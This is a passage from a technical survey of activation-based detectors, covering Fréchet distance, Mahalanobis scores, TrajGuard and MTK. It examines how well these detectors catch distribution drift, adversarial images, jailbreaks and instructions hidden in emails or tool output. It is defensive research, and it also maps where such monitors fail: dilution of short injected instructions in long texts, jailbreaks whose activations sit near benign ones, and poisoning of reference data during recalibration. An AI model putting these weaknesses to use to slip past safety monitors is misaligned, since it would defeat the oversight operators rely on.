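The choice of activations mattered more than the choice between the two activation-based measures. Averaging all patches lowered the Fréchet distance's correlation by 0.21, while replacing the distance with representation shift lowered it by 0.14. Averaging plausibly hurts because most of a slide can be healthy tissue that has little influence on the diagnosis. A detector for language models could have a similar problem if it averages activations over a long prompt in which only one sentence matters.

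The correlation of 0.70 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each model contributed only five comparisons, one for the whole set of new slides and one for each of the four subsets, and these sets overlap. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also chose 64 patches after trying numbers from 1 to 128 on the same data, which probably made the result look better than it would on another hospital's slides.

Sample size may also have contributed to the correlation. The plug-in estimate is higher for small samples, so 68 slides of lobular carcinoma would have a larger expected distance than 207 slides of ductal carcinoma even if both differed equally from the reference. The models were also less accurate on lobular carcinoma, so some of the apparent connection between distance and accuracy could come from the rarity of the disease. Repeating the calculation with random sets of 68 ductal slides would show how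 much.

The models were more accurate on ductal carcinoma than on slides from the original collection. The distance increases with any difference in the data, so, as Pocevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot distinguish helpful shifts from harmful ones. They suggest using it to decide where to look more closely. Many of the combinations of model and dataset with a distance above 0.5 had lost more than 0.05 in accuracy, but confirming a loss still requires some labelled slides.

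In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) used the Fréchet distance to create datasets with different amounts of shift, rather than to compare existing datasets. In metric learning, a network learns to give similar images similar activations, so that it can match pictures of things it never saw in training. Researchers usually test the network on a fixed set of new classes.

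Milbich and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier to calculate the squared Fréchet distance between training and test images. On a collection of bird species, the usual split, which puts different species in training and test, had a distance of 52.6, compared with 4.9 when both sets contained the same species. On a collection of car models, the corresponding distances were 8.6 and 2.3. New classes can therefore produce a small distance if they look much like the old ones.

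To make the test harder, the researchers swapped classes between the training and test sets. Each swap exchanged the training class whose mean activation was closest to the test set, relative to the training set, with the test class closest to the training set, relative to the test set. They repeated this until the distance between the sets stopped rising. They could increase it further by removing classes near the boundary, as long as half the data remained. The most difficult splits had distances above 200. For speed, the procedure chose classes using only the means, but the full Fréchet distance also rose with the swaps.

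They then trained several kinds of network on eight or nine splits of each collection. For every method and collection, the share of pictures whose closest match belonged to the correct class fell steadily as the distance rose. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the pathology study provides, because the researchers controlled the shift and varied it over a wide range.

But the splits were designed to separate the two sets as far as possible. Natural shifts may move activations in directions that matter less to the task. Splits with removed classes also had less training data, which can lower performance without any shift. Milbich and colleagues warn that distances from different collections may not be comparable, so a distance of 50 may not correspond to the same loss of accuracy in each.

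### Whether anyone attacked

None of these experiments included an attacker who tried to evade the detector. Trucks, foreign accents and slides from another hospital are useful substitutes for malicious inputs because they test whether a small group of unusual inputs can change the statistics of a batch. A detector that misses them may also miss attacks of similar size, but detecting them does not show that it would detect an attack, since an attacker can choose inputs that change the activations less.

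Harmless drift can also produce the pattern that the patent associates with malicious queries. When seascapes entered the stream, DriftLens's whole-batch distance rose, as did its per-label distances for glaciers and mountains. A rule that flags a possible attack whenever both kinds of distance are high would have raised a false alarm.

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on natural shifts and deliberate attacks. They trained the classifiers on recordings that focused on individual birds, then tested them on continuous recordings of whole habitats, with different microphones and background noise. One attack altered a recording slightly to move its activations as far as possible from those of the original. A new microphone can also move activations, so the size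 of a shift alone does not identify its cause.

Heinrich and colleagues found that adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs, helped with both natural shifts and attacks. It improved average precision on unaltered habitat recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms. For one model, it also raised a score measuring how well performance holds up under an attack on the activations, from 0.74 to 0.89. Natural shifts and attacks may therefore disturb some of the same features, which would make them harder to tell apart by distance alone.

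This confusion is a problem because attacks are rare. If the 5% of changed biographies were attacks and appeared in one window out of 1,000, only about one DriftLens alarm in 22 would be real at the rates in the table. Ordinary drift would add more false alarms.

Updating the reference in response to drift can also help an attacker. Greco and colleagues recommend repeating the offline phase after the classifier is retrained on new data. If an attacker supplied some of that data, its activations become part of the reference, and similar inputs will look normal from then on. Greco and colleagues say that human experts must check any incoming windows used to set thresholds, because the data arrive without labels. For a security monitor, the experts must look for malicious inputs as well as drift.

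## Experiments with adversarial images and malicious prompts

A Fréchet detector can catch an attack only if malicious inputs change the mean or covariance of the activations more than harmless variation does. Mei and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to detect model stealing, but very few published experiments appear to test it directly on adversarial images or malicious prompts. Most of the evidence comes from studies that analyze activations in other ways, including some that fit Gaussians to benign and malicious inputs but use a different distance to compare them.

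### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) ran batch tests such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on the images themselves, and reported that the tests flagged sets of 10 to 100 adversarial images with confidence. Later researchers found that MMD missed other attacks. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attributes this partly to the formula used to measure similarity, and shows that a formula based on a trained network's features detected the attacks.

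Lee et al. (2018) scored each image separately in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. At each of several layers, they stored a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then measured the image's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. They combined the layers' distances in a weighted sum. Their method uses almost the same stored statistics as a class-conditioned Fréchet detector but doesn't need a batch of images.

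The effect of an adversarial batch on the Fréchet distance should depend on the layer. In the earlier example, a neuron has a mean of −3 for cars and 3 for people, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. An attacker could alter a balanced batch so that the classifier labels every car a person and every person a car. At an early layer, the small changes to the pixels may hardly move the activations. The overall distance would then be close to 0, but the images labelled as people would have a mean of −3 instead of 3, so the class-conditioned squared distance would be about 36. The patent's rule would not flag this batch, because it requires both distances to be high. At the last layers, the activations match the new labels, and both distances may be low.

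EleutherAI has tested similar detectors on images and text in its work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces an answer through an unusual internal process. The group found adversarial images relatively easy to detect with standard techniques. Its language tests used models trained to answer correctly or wrongly depending on a name in the prompt, and detection was very good on many tasks but not all. Methods based on how the model computed its answer did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations. Methods that scored a whole batch together did better than those that scored inputs one at a time, which is encouraging for batch distances. The group did not test whether its detectors would withstand an attacker.

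### Near-normal coordinates in a language model

Most attacks on language models are either harmful requests, which openly ask for something the model should refuse, or jailbreaks, which wrap such a request in text that gets the model to comply. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation at all 32 layers of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, for 20,000 benign prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreaks made with seven methods.

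At each layer, Gao and colleagues compared the distribution of the activations' coordinates with a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, separately for benign and harmful prompts. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The values ranged from 0.003 in the first layers to 0.087 at layer 19. The researchers concluded that the normal approximation was valid because every value was below 0.1.

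That limit is generous, because two normal distributions with equal standard deviations also have a divergence of 0.087 when their means are about 0.9 standard deviations apart (or 0.7, if the calculation used base-2 logarithms). The fit was good enough for its purpose of designing a defence that pulls unusually high or low coordinates back towards the mean, but it is weaker support for a detector that uses Gaussian theory to set its threshold.

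It is also weak evidence about the joint distribution of the 4,096 coordinates. Gao and colleagues report one distribution per layer and class, so they appear to have pooled the coordinates. A pooled distribution can be normal even if no single neuron's activations are. For example, if each neuron always output its own constant value, and these values followed a bell curve across neurons, the pooled distribution would look normal.

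Testing every neuron separately would not show whether the activations are jointly normal either. Let X be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Y equal X or −X, depending on a coin toss. X and Y are each normal, and they are uncorrelated, but every point (X, Y) lies on one of two crossing lines. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would form a round cloud, yet its Fréchet distance from this distribution would be 0 because the formula uses only means and covariances. Detecting the difference requires a joint test, such as the Mardia test that Jayasumana and colleagues ran on image features.

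Gao and colleagues also found that small samples can be misleading. In a two-dimensional plot of 100 prompts of each kind, a straight line separated benign prompts from harmful ones. With 5,000 of each, the two groups overlapped and no straight line could separate them. In the full 4,096-dimensional activation space, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 100 points, even if the labels are random. Clear separation in a plot or a perfect classifier on a few hundred prompts is therefore weak evidence that the underlying distributions differ.

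Jailbreaks often had different activations from openly harmful prompts. At each layer, Gao and colleagues found a ball that contained 80% of the harmful activations, then counted how many jailbreaks fell inside it. For the attacks they plotted, the share stayed below 40%. A malicious reference set built from openly harmful requests, which are easy to find in public collections, may therefore not resemble most jailbreaks.

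### Coordinates with extreme values

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few coordinates have activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. These activations occur mostly at particular tokens, such as the first one, and stay nearly constant whatever the input.

One such coordinate can distort a test for normality. If 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one is always 100, the pooled standard deviation is 1.85. The divergence between a normal curve that wide and the other 4,095 coordinates is about 0.08, nearly as much as the largest value Gao and colleagues reported. The divergence alone therefore can't distinguish thousands of slightly non-normal neurons from a few extreme ones, though this does not show that extreme coordinates caused their result.

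The effect on an unscaled Fréchet distance can be much larger. A coordinate that averages 1,000 adds 100 to the squared distance if its mean changes by 1%. The means of four hundred ordinary neurons would each have to shift by half a standard deviation to add as much.

The problem is worse for a detector that treats every token as a data point. If a neuron's activation is 1,000 at the first token of each prompt and 0 at all other tokens, its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 99.5 for 100-token prompts, compared with 20 and 140 for 50-token prompts. The shorter prompts alone therefore add 10² + 40.5², or about 1,740, to the squared distance. Shifting all the other 4,095 neurons by half a standard deviation would add only 1,024.

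Leaving out the first token removes this particular effect. The designer can also limit each coordinate's contribution or leave out the extreme coordinates. Dividing by the reference standard deviation is riskier here, because some extreme coordinates hardly vary.

### TrajGuard: two Gaussians and the Mahalanobis distance

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that stores almost exactly what a Fréchet detector with two references would. At each of eight layers, they fit one Gaussian to the activations of 8,000 benign instructions and another to those of 10,000 malicious ones. They first reduce each activation to 64 principal components, which gives them at least 125 instructions per dimension, enough to estimate the covariances well.

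TrajGuard monitors the model while it writes its answer:

1. Average the activations of the last three tokens and reduce them to 64 components. At each of the eight layers, subtract the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious Gaussian from the distance to the benign one. A high result means the answer looks more malicious.
2. Take a mean of the last eight results at each layer, leaving out outliers, and average the layers.
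3. Blend this value with the previous score, which gets 80% of the weight.
4. If the score is above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a language model to judge whether the text is harmful.

The subtraction is justified because, if the distances are squared, half the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the activation's probability density under the malicious Gaussian to its density under the benign one, apart from a constant that can be included in the threshold. The paper gives its formula both with and without the square. For a single activation, the Fréchet distance does not account for the Gaussian's spread in each direction, so there is little reason to use it in detectors that classify one prompt or one token at a time.

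Liu and colleagues tested twelve jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Without a defence | With TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

These rates are for the whole system, including the language model that makes the final decision. The Gaussians alone are much less precise. On harmless prompts sent to Vicuna-7B, the system without that model raised the false positive rate by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system.

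Most of those false alarms probably came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. TrajGuard called the judge 0.47 times per question on XSTest, compared with 0.06 times per prompt on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The threshold was the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data, chosen to keep false positives to 0.5% or less. One likely reason for the higher rate is that the validation prompts differed from XSTest. Another is that the threshold limits the false alarm rate per score rather than per answer, and a long answer has many scores that could cross it.

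In the TrajGuard experiments, many jailbreaks had activations close to benign ones at the end of the prompt, and the activations moved towards the malicious Gaussian only as the model wrote its answer. For most attacks, TrajGuard raised an alarm after about 18 to 33 tokens. DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes, took 86 on average. A Fréchet detector that compared batches of prompts could therefore miss disguised attacks that it would catch from the activations of the answers, although by then the model may already have written part of the harmful text.

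Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reference distributions may need recalibration for specialised fields such as medicine or law, and for future attacks.

### How prompts move between layers

The same prompt can look malicious at one layer and benign at another. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built MTK, a detector based on these changes. It stores the last-token activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts at every layer and needs no jailbreak examples.

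For each new prompt, MTK sorts the 1,600 stored prompts at each layer from nearest to farthest and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, the average rank is 5.5. If 50 malicious prompts are nearer than any benign one, and the next ten prompts are benign, it is 55.5. A model with 32 layers gives a sequence of 32 averages. An anomaly detector trained only on the sequences of benign prompts flags the new prompt if its sequence is unusual.

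Zhang and colleagues plotted the sequences for jailbreaks made with AutoDAN, a method that searches for readable attack prompts. In layers 0 to 9, benign, malicious and jailbreak prompts were fairly close together. In layers 16 to 20 the jailbreaks had more malicious neighbours, and after about layer 22 they moved towards the benign prompts. This fits the idea that the model first represents a jailbreak as harmful and later as a prompt it should answer.

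If this pattern is general, a Fréchet detector that monitors only a late layer could measure just a small distance between a batch of jailbreaks and its benign reference. Averaging activations over layers could also make the two phases cancel out. It is safer to compute a separate distance at several layers and calibrate each one.

On Llama-2-7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks of one kind, while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 across ten kinds of attack. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, only about one in 54 flagged prompts is a jailbreak at a 5% false positive rate.

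MTK uses ranks, so its result, unlike the Fréchet distance, does not depend on the overall scale of a layer's activations. Ranks don't fully solve the problem of extreme coordinates, because MTK sorts the prompts using distances between activations, and one very large coordinate can determine the order.

Researchers disagree about which layers matter most. Gao and colleagues found the strongest shifts in the early and middle layers. They say that earlier studies differed on whether to favour early, middle or late layers partly because those studies used about 100 prompts. Gao and colleagues compared layers in only one model, so their finding may not apply to others.

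### Treating a prompt's tokens as the batch

The tokens of one benign prompt don't behave like a random sample from the tokens of all benign prompts. Using the Fréchet distance on a single prompt relies on the assumption that they do, even though a designer could compute a mean and covariance from the prompt's hundreds of tokens.

A benign prompt differs from a reference pooled over many prompts mainly because its tokens share a topic, a language and a style. Suppose that, in one direction, the average activation of a prompt varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and the tokens within a prompt vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The variances add, so the pooled tokens have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. A typical benign prompt's mean is off by about 3, which adds 9 to the squared distance, and its standard deviation is 4 instead of 5, which adds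 1. The expected squared distance is therefore 10, mostly because of the topic, even for a harmless prompt with unlimited tokens.

The small-sample excess also depends on prompt length. In a layer with 4,096 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, it would be about 6,400 for 200 independent tokens and 5,600 for 400, so a threshold calibrated on long prompts would flag harmless short ones.

An operator can correct for some of this by computing the distance for many individual benign prompts and setting a separate threshold for each range of prompt lengths. Topics are harder because there are so many. It may help to subtract the prompt's own mean from its tokens and compare only the covariances, which removes the 9 in the example. However, the detector can then no longer detect attacks that shift the whole prompt in one direction, and the covariances may still depend on the topic.

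Attacks hidden in long documents are also hard to detect. If a malicious instruction takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token email, it makes up 1% of the batch, and the rest of the email dilutes its effect just as ordinary traffic dilutes a rare attack. Comparing overlapping stretches of the email would reduce the dilution but leave fewer tokens for estimating each covariance. TrajGuard avoids the problem by scoring each token and looking for several high scores in a row, so it doesn't need the covariance of the new tokens.

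The detector can instead batch prompts by user or by time, with one activation per prompt, as in the patent's language-model variant. This makes the independence assumption more reasonable, but the detector can respond only after several prompts have arrived.

### Attacks and their sources

Researchers usually collect malicious prompts from one set of sources and benign prompts from another. Gao and colleagues, for instance, took their benign prompts from Alpaca and their harmful prompts from safety-test collections. Any difference in length, format or topic between the collections then looks like a difference between benign and malicious activations.

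Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse detectors of malicious prompts perform on datasets they were not trained on. He gathered about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets and trained linear classifiers on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.996 under the usual evaluation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. He then merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, and held out each in turn while training on the others. The AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

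These figures also suggest that malicious prompts have a different mean. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.996 means that the group means are about 3.8 standard deviations apart along the direction the classifier uses, and an AUROC of 0.912 means that they are about 1.9 apart. The shift in the mean is therefore still sizeable on unfamiliar datasets, but only about half as large as the usual evaluation suggests. An unscaled Fréchet distance may not detect it, because the shift could lie in a direction with little variance.

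Accuracy varies widely around the average from one dataset to another. The table shows the accuracy on some of the datasets when the classifier was trained only on the others.

| Dataset held out | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool responses | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Open harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Mostly instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1% |
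| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Benign instructions | 99.6% |
| Enron | Benign business emails | 82.6% |

The classifier caught 91% of the attacks in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench, although both contain the same general kind of attack. Detection also depended on the model and the layer. A classifier on the small Qwen-3.5-2B model detected none of InjecAgent's attacks. Accuracy on BIPIA was 7% at layer 19 and 63% at layer 31, while accuracy on HarmBench hardly changed.

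The Enron result is the most worrying for monitoring. The classifier flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in a separate test set when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from using the same layer's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time, so the activations clearly carry a lot of information about the source.

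This problem will probably affect a Fréchet detector more than it affected Fomin's classifiers. A trained classifier can learn to ignore differences that occur among both benign and malicious prompts, whereas the Fréchet distance to a benign reference includes every difference in the mean and covariance. Batching makes the problem worse because, if one prompt is usually enough to identify its dataset, 100 prompts from the same source will be even easier to identify. A batch of harmless emails could therefore get a very high score when compared with a reference made of short questions.

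The Fréchet detector's closest relative in Fomin's tests was a classifier that compares Mahalanobis distances using only class means and covariances. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for a classifier trained on the same activations. On BIPIA its accuracy was 32.0%, about half the trained classifier's. Its false alarm rate on Enron emails was about ten percentage points lower than the trained classifier's, and it was competitive with it on direct attacks such as AdvBench. The mean and covariance seem more useful against direct attacks than against instructions buried in a longer text.

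Removing information about which dataset an input came from is difficult. Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the classifier. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify the dataset apparently overlap with those that identify attacks, so a Fréchet detector that ignored the dataset directions would miss some attacks.

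Unfamiliar kinds of attack in some held-out datasets may also explain part of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912. A detector will face unfamiliar attacks in use as well, so the lower figure is still the better guide to its performance.

### The choice of benign prompts

False alarm rates depend heavily on which benign prompts the test includes. Zhang and colleagues calibrated several published detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested them on safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. HSF, which classifies hidden activations, flagged 32% of these prompts, while HiddenDetect, another activation-based detector, flagged only 6%. Adding such prompts to HSF's training data as benign examples lowered its false positive rate to 27%, but also lowered the share of jailbreaks it caught from 38% to 23%.

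Adding these prompts to a Fréchet detector's benign reference widens the reference's covariance and moves its mean towards the attacks. It may be better to keep them as a separate benign reference and raise an alarm only if a batch is far from both references. This requires enough of these prompts to estimate a second covariance, and it gives an attacker a second region in which to avoid detection.

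Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted seven families of jailbreaks and four sets of benign prompts along three principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including those from XSTest. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots alone aren't enough to determine whether all the attacks share a direction in the full activation space. Groups that overlap in a three-dimensional plot can be separate in other dimensions, and the plot's axes can change with the benign set.

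If the attack families are far apart, a single malicious reference is a poor choice. Suppose that one neuron's activations have a mean of −5 for one attack family, 5 for a second, equally common family, and 0 for benign prompts, all with a standard deviation of 1. Pooling the two families gives a malicious reference with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.1. A batch entirely from the second family has a squared distance of 25 from the benign reference and about 42 from the malicious one, so a rule that picks the nearer reference classifies the attack as benign. Separate references for each family would solve this, as long as new attacks belong to one of those families.

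An attacker who knows the detector may also try to keep the activations close to the benign reference.

An operator can measure distances between harmless collections to check how much of a large distance comes from the source of the inputs. If ordinary emails are as far from the reference as emails with hidden instructions are, the detector is only distinguishing emails from the reference data. The fairest comparison uses the same emails with and without the malicious instruction, because their format, topic and writing style are almost identical. It should also include versions with a harmless instruction added at the same point, since any inserted sentence changes the activations.
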